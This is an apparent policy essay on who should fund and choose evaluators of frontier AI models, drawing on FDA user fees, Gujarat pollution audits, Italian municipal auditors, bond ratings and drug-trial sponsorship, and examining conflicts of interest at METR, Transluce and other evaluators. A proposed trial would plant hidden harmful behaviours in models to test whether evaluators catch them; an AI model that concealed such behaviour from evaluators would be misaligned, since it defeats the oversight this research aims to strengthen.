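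The remaining criteria concern the method, including how much access to the model the designers need and how much the work costs. These criteria often conflict with the first group. A test that must be adapted to each new model requires deep access, which a public institute may not have. The developer has that access, but it also has the strongest interest in an easy test.

Thurnherr and colleagues are cautious about the state's supposed strengths. They point out that much of the work on biological tests needs no security clearance, such as testing how well a model can help a user troubleshoot a laboratory method. They also expect agencies to be slow to build expertise in a new field, because officials are wary of risking taxpayers' money on work whose value is uncertain. A startup is freer to try a strange idea for a test. Governments therefore have good reason to pay for some tests that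 others write, and to keep for themselves the ones that depend on secrets.

### Plans for an American regulator

The American proposals would mostly have the state oversee evaluators rather than test models itself. Under the two federal bills it would license private evaluators, and Hassabis would have it supervise an industry-funded standards body. According to Nguyen and colleagues, developers would submit models to that body up to thirty days before release, and it would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of deploying a model in the United States.

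Three days after Hassabis published the plan in July 2026, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on. The Accord that followed in September created no such body and left companies to find their own evaluators. Amodei has since gone further than Hassabis. According to White's summary, his principles for legislation include a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. Enforcing that limit would require inspectors with a continuing right to see inside the companies, because testing finished models for a month would not be enough.

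Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi, formerly chief AI adviser at NIST, know the agencies such a body would deal with. Besides separating industry money from the writing of standards and tying funding to access, they and Duffy want the body to decide how to handle secrets before it makes its first classified finding. A small group with security clearance would pass on intelligence about threats to improve the tests, but the government would not write the tests. The public would see ratings, the developer would get confidential findings, and the details of dangerous abilities would stay classified. The three expect officials to classify more and more without these tiers.

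A body with early access to every leading model would be a major target for espionage, and would need protection that most evaluators have never had to think about. But if the intelligence agencies took it over to protect it, the public would lose the independent reports it was created to produce.

The other requirements concern the body's credibility. Because the science is immature and models keep changing, Nguyen and colleagues would have it certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single model at one point in time, and describe its early results as provisional. They would make evaluation a stable career, with scholarships in return for public service and rules against using the job as a stepping stone to a developer. They would also reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and funding for testing effects on privacy and other rights.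 These measures would add costs and disagreements, but other countries have little reason to trust an American body funded by American companies.

### Annual budgets or user fees

A public evaluator can get its money from annual legislative appropriations or from user fees charged to the companies it examines. Appropriations keep it free of industry money but expose it to budget disputes. NIST had to send much of its staff home during the 43-day federal shutdown in autumn 2025. Britain's funding plan for AISI covers several years, which makes hiring easier, although a later government can revise it.

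The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, is the best-known test of user fees. Congress introduced them in 1992, when drug companies and patients, many of them with AIDS, were complaining about slow reviews. The companies agreed to pay in exchange for more reviewers and review deadlines. The fee for a new drug application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026, and companies also pay a yearly fee for each approved product. The FDA aims to review 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority ones within six. For entirely new drugs, the clock starts after an initial filing period of 60 days.

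Industry fees now provide nearly half of the FDA's budget and roughly two-thirds of what it spends on human drugs. This differs from the developer-paid model because a company owes the fee whatever the FDA decides and cannot take its drug to another American regulator. To keep industry from paying for everything, Congress made the fees lapse unless it also appropriates a minimum amount of tax money.

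Median approval times for new drugs roughly halved during the 1990s, although they had begun to fall before the fees took effect. In 2008, the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that any extra harm from unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most 56,000.

The deadlines had a worse effect on some individual decisions. Also in 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that approvals bunched in the last two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those months were several times more likely than others to leave the market later for safety reasons. The FDA disputed some of the data, and the number of withdrawn drugs was small. But the finding is plausible, since a reviewer with an unresolved doubt and two weeks left has a reason to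 stop looking. It also suggests that the deadlines did more damage than the fees, because every application brought in money, while the safety problems were concentrated among drugs approved just before a deadline.

The case for speed is weaker for AI than for drugs. Patients can die waiting for a delayed drug, whereas a few weeks' delay to a new model mostly costs its developer revenue. Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees, and the FDA's experience supports that as long as the fees aren't tied to fast decisions. AI companies will certainly ask for fast decisions in return. The FDA negotiates its performance goals with the drug industry every five years, before Congress renews the fees, and the current agreement runs out in September 2027.

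Hassabis's thirty days would be much less time than the FDA allows itself to decide on a new drug, so the law would have to specify what happens if the evaluator misses the deadline. If the developer could then release the model without approval, it would gain by answering questions slowly. If the developer had to wait until the evaluator finished, it would have a reason to hand over everything promptly, but an understaffed agency could delay a product indefinitely. A workable rule might not count the days the evaluator spends waiting for the developer, and might let the agency extend the deadline once if it publishes its reasons.

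## Does it matter who pays?

The four models part first over money. People who want donors, a fund or the state to pay all suspect that an evaluator will go easy on a company that can hire it again. But the strength of that temptation depends on more than the fee. An evaluator that cared only about money would gain from softening a finding when

q × V > p × L.

On the left, q is how much softening a finding raises the chance that the developer hires the evaluator again, and V is the profit from that future work. On the right, p is the chance that somebody exposes the softening, and L is what the evaluator would then lose.

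Suppose a follow-on contract would bring an evaluator $10 million in profit. The developer is 90% likely to offer it after a mild report and 60% likely after a harsh one, so q is 0.3 and softening is worth $3 million on average. If the chance of exposure is 5% and exposure would cost the evaluator $40 million in other business, the expected loss is $2 million, so softening is profitable. It would stop being profitable if the chance of exposure rose above 7.5%, or the loss above $60 million.

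Real evaluators rarely make this calculation. Some would rather lose the contract than mislead anyone, while others unconsciously favour whoever hired them. Still, the inequality shows where the pressure comes from. The table starts from the same figures and changes one term at a time.

| Arrangement | Term that changes | Expected gain from softening | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses and pays | None | $3 million | $2 million |
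| The same, but an accreditor can bar the evaluator from all such work | L rises to $100 million | $3 million | $5 million |
| The same, but another body repeats one evaluation in five and always spots softening | p rises to at least 20% | $3 million | At least $8 million |
| A fund pays and assigns the evaluator | q falls to zero | $0 | $2 million |
| Donors pay | V falls to zero | $0 | $2 million |
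| The state evaluates | V falls to zero | $0 | $2 million |

The zeros cover only money from the developer. A foundation or a minister may also prefer one finding to another, and can reward the evaluator for it. V also doesn't have to be cash, since an evaluator may value continued access to the developer's models.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. On paper, the system had several of the safeguards people now propose for AI. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for false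 reports.

In practice, a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, which was less than it cost to take the samples and test them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, inferred that auditors often skipped some of the measurements. To test a different system, they ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

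1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
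4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks.

The repeat checks also showed how inaccurate audits were under the old rules. Auditors reported only 7% of plants as over the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeat readings were over it. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the repeat checks found only 19%. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

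The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once (15 in the second year), and these firms reported more pollution at the plants where they worked under the new rules, so better auditors replacing worse ones can't explain the change. Some false reporting continued, and auditors under the new rules still put 39% of particle readings in the narrow band below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

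Plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly through cleaner water. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this estimate, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over.

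The four reforms were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool. Random assignment lowered q, because a plant could no longer reward a lenient auditor by rehiring it. The repeat checks raised p. The higher fee may have raised L by giving auditors more to lose if the regulator decertified them, and the accuracy bonus paid them directly for honesty.

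When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at the plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, interrupting a decline. This suggests that the bonus mattered, although the researchers didn't randomise its timing. There is also tentative evidence that the repeat checks had a separate effect. Duflo and colleagues doubt that paying auditors from a central pool would work by itself, since plants could still look for a lenient auditor. A voluntary AI fund that let each developer pick its evaluator would have the same weakness.

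### Choosing auditors in Italian towns

A reform in Italy comes closer to separating the choice of auditor from the payment. Every Italian municipality must have professional auditors check its budget, and until 2012 the mayor in effect chose them. A law passed during the 2011 debt crisis replaced the mayor's choice with a random draw from a public list. The rules on auditors' pay, which left mayors little discretion, stayed the same.

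Each town switched to the draw when its auditor's term ran out, so some switched up to three years before others. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, used this staggered timing to compare 5,603 municipalities. After the switch, towns' net budget surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%. They achieved this by collecting more property tax, without cutting spending.

Under the old system, only auditors in their first term could hope that the mayor would reappoint them. The reform improved finances more in towns where the outgoing auditor had been in a first term. Vannutelli treats this result as suggestive, but it bears directly on q and is what the inequality predicts.

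The draw also broke personal ties. Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited, and afterwards fewer than 1% did. The gains came from towns whose new auditor lived at least an hour away. A pooled fund that assigned evaluators by lot might therefore do some good by reducing personal ties between evaluators and the companies they evaluate, apart from any effect of changing who pays.

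Random assignment also has a drawback, because an auditor drawn by lot may know less about the client. In a later summary, Vannutelli reports that the benefits grew with auditors' expertise, which suggests a trade-off between reducing bias and having well-informed auditors. The reform was also partly undone in 2019, when large municipalities won back the right to choose the heads of their auditing committees.

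### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For four years, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds under different payment models.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bonds. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. For an issuer, the increase was worth roughly $51,000 a year in lower interest, in 1974 dollars.

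S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in higher fees. This fits the inequality, because a higher fee means a larger V. The pattern also makes it harder to argue that S&P was only correcting ratings that had been too strict.

However, a company that pays for its rating may also tell the agency more. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default, compared with those paid by investors. On this reading, the higher ratings contained better information. Both accounts could be true, since an agency could learn more from its clients and still inflate the ratings of the most lucrative ones. Similarly, a developer might open its records to an evaluator it has chosen and trusts, and the evaluator could learn more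 but still judge the developer too favourably.

Better information is a less convincing explanation for a later change at Moody's. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, in *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?*, found that after Moody's listed its shares in 2000, its ratings became more favourable to issuers than S&P's, with little sign that they had become more informative. Issuers had already been paying Moody's for thirty years, so the payment model had not changed. But Moody's had new owners who wanted growth. This is a reason to look at who owns a commercial evaluator as well as who pays it.

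Having someone else pay doesn't guarantee neutrality either. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings favoured the interests of the investors paying for them. This bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. An insurer or large business customer that pays for AI evaluations could introduce a similar bias, which is an argument for having many payers with different interests.

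### Drug trials and their sponsors

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on sponsorship. Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

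| Outcome in sponsored studies | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 | – |

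A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 independent trials favoured a drug, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The figure for harms is too uncertain to support a conclusion either way. The last row is especially relevant to evaluators, who can soften a report without changing any measurements by writing a conclusion milder than the data support.

In the University of Sydney's *Pharma funding biases results of drug trials* (2017), Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called this "definitive evidence" of bias in drug studies. That seems too strong, because the review graded the evidence as moderate at best. Some of the pattern has innocent explanations. For example, a company might pay mainly for trials of drugs it has good reason to think will work. It might also compare its drug with a weak competitor, which is less innocent but doesn't require falsifying results. Careless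 methods are an unlikely explanation, because Cochrane found that sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, tested these explanations by comparing trials in which different funders had tested the same pairs of psychiatric drugs. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Overall, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer or marketer was involved in the trial. Companies did test better drugs and choose weaker competitors, but this gap remained when Oostrom compared trials of the same two drugs.

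Most of the gap arose because trials that made the sponsor's drug look good were more likely to be published. Adding unpublished trials to the data shrank the gap. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance.

A developer could create the same bias even with honest evaluators, by commissioning five evaluations and publicising only the best two. A central fund that chose the evaluators would not prevent this if the developer still controlled which results were published. A public register listing every evaluation before it began would help under any funding model, and would probably cost much less than a levy.

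### How far this carries over to AI

This evidence makes it likely that letting AI developers choose and pay their evaluators will tilt some findings in the developers' favour, but the size of the effect is much harder to predict. The regulator in Gujarat barely read auditors' reports, whereas other researchers scrutinise the work that METR and Apollo Research publish. Nobody knows how many AI evaluation reports are false, so we can't assume that reform could remove 80% of them.

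The small number of clients increases the pressure. Langenbucher (2026) explains in *AI Gatekeepers* that an auditor with many clients has a reason not to risk its reputation for one of them, but that this can fail when a single client's fees become too important. Suppose an evaluator's clients are all worth the same, and that if exposed it would lose every client except the one it favoured. With n clients, L is then (n − 1) × V, and softening is profitable when q > p × (n − 1). If q is 0.3, an evaluator with 21 clients would profit from softening only if the chance of exposure were below 1.5%. With four clients, the threshold rises to 10%.

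Evaluators are also scarce, which gives them some protection against pressure from clients. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. An evaluator with a queue of other work can replace a lost contract quickly, so V is smaller than the contract's full profit. This protection will weaken if the field grows enough that evaluators have to compete for clients.

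Scarcity also makes random assignment difficult. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could all take the same measurements, whereas AI evaluators specialise. A fund couldn't send a group that studies deception to test a model's knowledge of viruses. If only two organisations could do a job well, picking one at random would still prevent the developer from choosing, but the developer could build friendly relationships with both.

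The lack of settled methods for measuring AI models probably matters more than the number of clients. In Gujarat, a second team could test for the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same method. But two honest AI evaluators can get different results because one wrote better instructions for the model or gave it better tools. This makes a softened finding hard to tell from a reasonable disagreement, which lowers p. An accuracy bonus could also backfire, because evaluators might aim for the result they expect the checking team to get. Repeat checks would work best for automated tests on a fixed version of a model, and worst for judgements about whether a developer's risk report is convincing.

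A delay in exposing a mistake also reduces the expected loss. A pollution auditor's mistake could come to light within days, and a bad bond rating when the issuer defaults, but an evaluator who wrongly reassures the public about a rare catastrophe may not be proved wrong for years, if ever. In the first example, if exposure came five years later and the evaluator discounted future losses at 10% a year, the $40 million loss would be worth about $25 million today, and the expected loss would fall from $2 million to $1.2 million. The people who wrote the report might also have left by then.

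Accurate reports might also have less effect on AI developers than they had on plants in Gujarat, where plant operators knew that the regulator would punish the worst offenders. The EU's AI Office can fine developers, but elsewhere a report's effect depends mostly on embarrassment, customers and the developer's own conscience.

### A trial among AI evaluators

A trial could settle much of this if it varied who chooses the evaluator and who pays it separately. The smallest useful version might need about 120 evaluations:

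| | The developer pays | A fund pays |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses the evaluator | 30 evaluations | 30 evaluations |
| A random draw chooses the evaluator | 30 evaluations | 30 evaluations |

The fee, the access, the publication terms and the chance of a repeat check would have to be the same in all four groups. Otherwise, the trial would repeat Gujarat's problem of changing several things at once.

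The organisers would also need to know the right answers. They could plant flaws, such as a hidden harmful behaviour in a model or a gap in a developer's monitoring, and see whether evaluators reported them. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument for a similar method, in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes what is being monitored and checks whether the monitor reports the change. Some evaluations should contain no planted flaw, so that evaluators couldn't do well by reporting one every time.

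The main measure would be how often an evaluator missed or played down a planted flaw. Readers who didn't know who had chosen or paid the evaluator could compare each report's conclusions with its results, to catch the kind of softening the drug studies revealed. The same organisations should work in several of the groups, as some audit firms did in Gujarat, so that the organisers could tell whether developers were choosing lenient evaluators or making ordinary ones more lenient.

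If evaluators missed or played down 30% of flaws under one arrangement and 10% under another, 120 evaluations would probably be enough to detect the difference.[^2] Twelve organisations could do ten each, which would take each of them 10 to 20 weeks at a week or two per evaluation. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 30% to 20%, would take nearly 600 evaluations. Both totals would need to be somewhat higher, because evaluations by the same organisation tend to resemble one another.

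Getting developers to take part might be harder than finding evaluators. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* describes how Gujarat's regulator approved the changes and joined the study team. Plants under the new rules had to use the auditor they were given. An AI trial would need either similar legal backing or several developers willing to accept evaluators they hadn't chosen. The contracts would also have to be real, and developers in the groups that chose their own evaluators would have to be free to decide whom to rehire, because an evaluator with no future business at stake would have no reason to soften its findings.

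If random assignment accounts for most of the benefit, as the Italian evidence hints, developers could keep paying evaluators a fixed fee while someone else chose which evaluator they got. Honest reporting would then not require a levy, though a levy might still help raise money. If the source of the money itself matters, licensing evaluators would not be enough to make their results trustworthy while developers still paid them. Even a good trial would probably understate the pressure on evaluators, because no planted flaw could threaten a launch worth billions of dollars.

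[^2]: Each side of the comparison needs about 7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.2², or 59 evaluations, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Every evaluation counts in both comparisons (who chooses and who pays), so 120 are enough for both. Testing whether the two changes reinforce each other would take many more.

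## Donors' shareholdings and evaluators' personal ties

An evaluator that refuses fees can still have reasons to go easy on a developer. Its donors may own shares in the company, and its staff may have worked there, hope to work there, or socialise with its employees. Critics focused on these ties in autumn 2026, after Amodei named METR as the kind of outsider that should check Anthropic.

### From Anthropic's shares to evaluators' salaries

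The money trail that critics cite most often starts with Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook:

1. In 2021, Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round.
2. He later put the shares into Good Ventures, the foundation he set up with his wife, Cari Tuna.
3. Good Ventures supplies most of the money that Coefficient Giving distributes.
4. Coefficient Giving makes grants to evaluators, and to other organisations that fund evaluators.

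Good Ventures does not appear to have published the current size of its stake. The figure in circulation comes from Bass (2026), a hostile critic who claimed on X that the shares had grown from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. The numbers are at least plausible. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, so $500 million would have been about 0.8% of the company. The same share would be worth $7.7 billion if Anthropic were worth about $950 billion, and *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) called it a trillion-dollar business in September 2026. But anyone could have calculated the larger figure by scaling up the smaller one in line with Anthropic's valuation, so the match doesn't confirm it. American foundations have to list their investments in their tax returns, but the return for 2026 isn't due until 2027.

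The money reaches some evaluators much more directly than others.

| Evaluator | Route from Good Ventures | Amount | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | $47.85 million, about 96% of listed donations | Epoch AI's own list |
| Redwood Research | Coefficient Giving | $36 million | Stan's reporting |
| METR | Coefficient Giving, then a programme at RAND | $10 million | Gyges's account |

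METR's public list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. It includes Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds, but not the names of their donors. RAND isn't listed either, but METR acknowledges "many others" without naming them all, so RAND's absence doesn't contradict Gyges. If the $10 million was part of METR's $71 million in new commitments, it was about 14% of the total. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that RAND would pass the money to METR, but admits to having no proof.

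The evidence doesn't support Bass's conclusion that METR "is on Anthropic's payroll". Even if his figure for the stake is right, an evaluator would lose too little from a damning report for many people to bend a finding over it. American foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their investment assets a year, so $7.7 billion in shares would mean about $385 million in annual giving. If a damning report cut Anthropic's value by 10%, which would be an extraordinary effect for one report, the foundation's minimum giving would fall by $38.5 million a year, and an evaluator that received 1% of its grants would lose $385,000.

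Epoch AI is far more exposed, because it has no other donor of comparable size. But it mostly publishes benchmarks and trend data, which leave less room for leniency than a verdict on a company's safety. A grant-maker could also favour evaluators who share its hopes for Anthropic, regardless of the share price, and the arithmetic above does not account for that.

METR's list of funders also shows two more direct links to Anthropic, which Bass and Gyges don't discuss. When Anthropic announced its 2021 funding round, it named Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and former Google head Eric Schmidt as another investor. METR lists Schmidt Sciences, one of Schmidt's philanthropies, and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Tallinn's money. METR doesn't state how much came from either source, or whether the two men still hold their shares.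 Knowing the amounts and the current shareholdings would be more useful for judging METR's independence from Anthropic than knowing about the RAND grant.

### Gifts from developers' own staff

In 2025, employees of two companies that Transluce might evaluate supplied 38% of its revenue through unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. Anthropic employees gave 32% and OpenAI employees gave 6%. Transluce took no money from the companies themselves, and as of November 2026 it had carried out no paid evaluations.

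Transluce deserves credit for publishing the figures, which are more useful than a list of names without amounts. However, the figures don't show how many people gave. If 30 Anthropic employees supplied the 32%, none of them has much influence alone, but if one person did, Transluce has a strong reason not to offend that donor. Either way, these donors probably have much of their wealth in Anthropic, so a fall in its value could reduce all their gifts at once.

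Employees of OpenAI's main rival gave Transluce more than five times as much as OpenAI's own employees did, so a suspicious reader might expect Transluce to be too harsh on OpenAI in its pilot there. When Transluce publishes findings about a system, its policy requires it to disclose any funding from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors, or the employees of either.

Anthropic's public listing could make such gifts much larger. The company filed to go public in October 2026, and each of its seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). A founder with 1% of a trillion-dollar company would have $8 billion to give. A foundation with that sum would have to pay out about $400 million a year, more than five times the $71 million METR raised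 in its recent campaign.

METR's ban on gifts from developers' employees would keep that money out while the founders still worked at Anthropic. But the ban, as worded on METR's website, doesn't mention former employees. Transluce's definition also counts only people whom a developer employed at the time of the gift, so a founder could retire with billions of dollars in Anthropic shares and make a donation that Transluce wouldn't have to include in its percentage. Despite METR's ban, an employee's money could also reach METR through a pooled fund, if the employee didn't ask for it to go there.

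The flotation could also remove some conflicts. Shares in a private company are often hard to sell. Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly and any lock-up period has passed, Good Ventures could sell its stake and invest in something unrelated to AI. Critics could then fairly ask any foundation that kept its shares why it had done so.

Transluce, as an organisation, holds no equity in AI developers. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in AI shares and would have to decide whether to buy Anthropic's. A team with employee-like access to a developer will know things that could move the developer's share price, so tipping off a donor could be a crime as well as a breach of trust.

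### Careers and friendships

The critics have firmer evidence for their claims about people than for their claims about money. In November 2026, Bak-Coleman mapped the links among AI companies, charities and the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members. One example is Page Hedley, the chief executive of Guidelight, which works on AI standards. Hedley has advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, and run the AI programme at Longview, whose pooled funds support METR. Another is Rajiv Dattani, who sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Dattani also co-founded the AI Underwriting Company, according to the list of signatories to the Forum's letter, so a member of METR's board has a business in insuring AI risks.

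Such careers don't show that anyone slanted a report. People who understand frontier AI have usually learned about it at a developer or at one of the few organisations that study developers. Bak-Coleman accepts that some may have sold their shares or changed their views. He objects to the structure, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support the evaluators. He asks how the public would react if investors in oil companies had set up the bodies that assess them. It's a good question, although many of the donors in this case gave money because they feared the technology, so their bias, if any, might be towards alarm.

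Gyges's most serious objection concerns friendships between METR staff and AI company employees. METR has acknowledged that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and at the time it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosted some AI lab staff. Gyges also points to Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky once ran Coefficient Giving, which, under its old name of Open Philanthropy, funded the organisation that METR grew out of. Gyges concedes that METR has mostly cut its funding tie to Coefficient Giving, though several prominent METR employees used to work there.

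According to Gyges, an accountant who had lived with or dated people at the company under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. In 2016, the accounting firm Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle American regulators' charges over close relationships in two audits. One partner had become too friendly with a client's finance chief, and a member of another audit team was in a romantic relationship with a client's chief accounting officer. Gyges goes too far in calling Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors a malicious lie, but is right that METR's social ties would cause trouble in an accounting firm.

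Friendship is also harder to deal with than money, because an evaluator can return a donation but can't reasonably ask its staff to drop their friends. It can still keep close friends and former partners of a developer's managers off that developer's evaluation, and it can move to a different building.

### The rules on conflicts

AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025, is the main attempt at common rules for evaluators. It includes a checklist for each evaluation. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to use AEF-1. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*, so evaluators wrote these rules for themselves.

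Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, complains that almost all of AEF-1's 39 references concern AI and that it ignores what other fields have learned about conflicts of interest. The table compares AEF-1's specific provisions with practice in medicine and science and with the rules for auditors of listed American companies.

| Tie | AEF-1 | Medicine and science | US financial auditors |
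|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the company | Disclosure of direct holdings | Disclosure | Audit staff may not own any |
| Current job at the company | A checklist question | Disclosure | Forbidden |
| Past job or consulting | No specific question | The journal *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months | Former employees may not audit periods when they worked there |
| Job talks with the company | No specific question | Varies | The auditor must report them and leave the audit |
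| Family | Direct shareholdings of spouses, partners and dependants | Varies | Spouses and dependants face the same ban on shares, and some rules cover siblings |
| Ties to a competitor | Disclosure of a competitor's stake in the evaluator | US heart associations bar affected panellists from voting | No general ban |
| Donors' shares in the company | No disclosure required, according to Bak-Coleman | Authors name their funders | Donors don't pay for audits |

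A general clause in AEF-1 also requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Read generously, the clause covers everything in the table. But Bak-Coleman's complaint is that the checklist doesn't prompt people to think about the less obvious ties, and two of METR's reports give that complaint some support.

One of them is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A member of the team was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR correctly answered no to the checklist question about whether any evaluator also works for the developer, but it disclosed the talks under the general clause, which is how Bak-Coleman knew about them.

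Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI among other companies. Bak-Coleman points out that the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his recent employment, which a journal would have required him to declare if it asked authors for ties from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found a similar omission at Transluce, where Luke Hewitt co-authored an evaluation of how several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, behaved on mental health. Hewitt had earlier consulted for OpenAI on how AI might persuade people, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its safety document for GPT-4o. None of this shows that either man's work was biased, and a former employee might also be unusually hard on an old employer, but readers should have been told about these ties.

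The job talks are a harder case because disclosure may not have been enough. Under METR's conflict policy, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, staff must write down the full details of a possible conflict and what the person involved contributed, then ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially less trust in the assessment if METR published all this. This rule improves on a checklist in that it can cover a friendship or a job offer that nobody thought to list, but its weakness is that METR's own staff have to imagine how an outsider would react.

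That outsider would probably care about the job talks. The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), so one person's judgement could carry a lot of weight. Anthropic had also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers had to rely on the team's judgement. It isn't clear which finding Anthropic would have preferred, since an estimate that its models were improving twice as fast as before might please investors and alarm regulators. Under the accountants' rule, the evaluator would have left the team when the talks began, and a colleague would have reviewed the work already done. METR could adopt that rule with little disruption, since it would affect only people in job talks with the company they were assessing.

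Goodfire's work for OpenAI tests the rules on competitors, because Anthropic had already invested in Goodfire. AEF-1 prohibits the developer under evaluation from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator, but doesn't expressly prohibit a rival from having it. If Anthropic still holds its shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would then allow it to continue the work. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

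Anthropic's stake might tempt Goodfire to be hard on OpenAI, while OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire might tempt it to be lenient. There is no reason to think these pressures would cancel out. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a sensible compromise for people who write medical guidelines. An expert with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, Goodfire could examine OpenAI's models and report its findings, while somebody without a stake in either company decided whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough.

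The rules on relatives' shareholdings all have gaps. Bak-Coleman imagines a founder who gives his shares to his sister before leaving to start an evaluation body. No item in AEF-1's checklist specifically covers this case. The American rules for auditors might not cover it either, because they mostly consider a sibling's shares only when the holding is very large or gives control of the company. A broad test like METR's would handle the case better than either, provided the evaluator disclosed the sister's shares.

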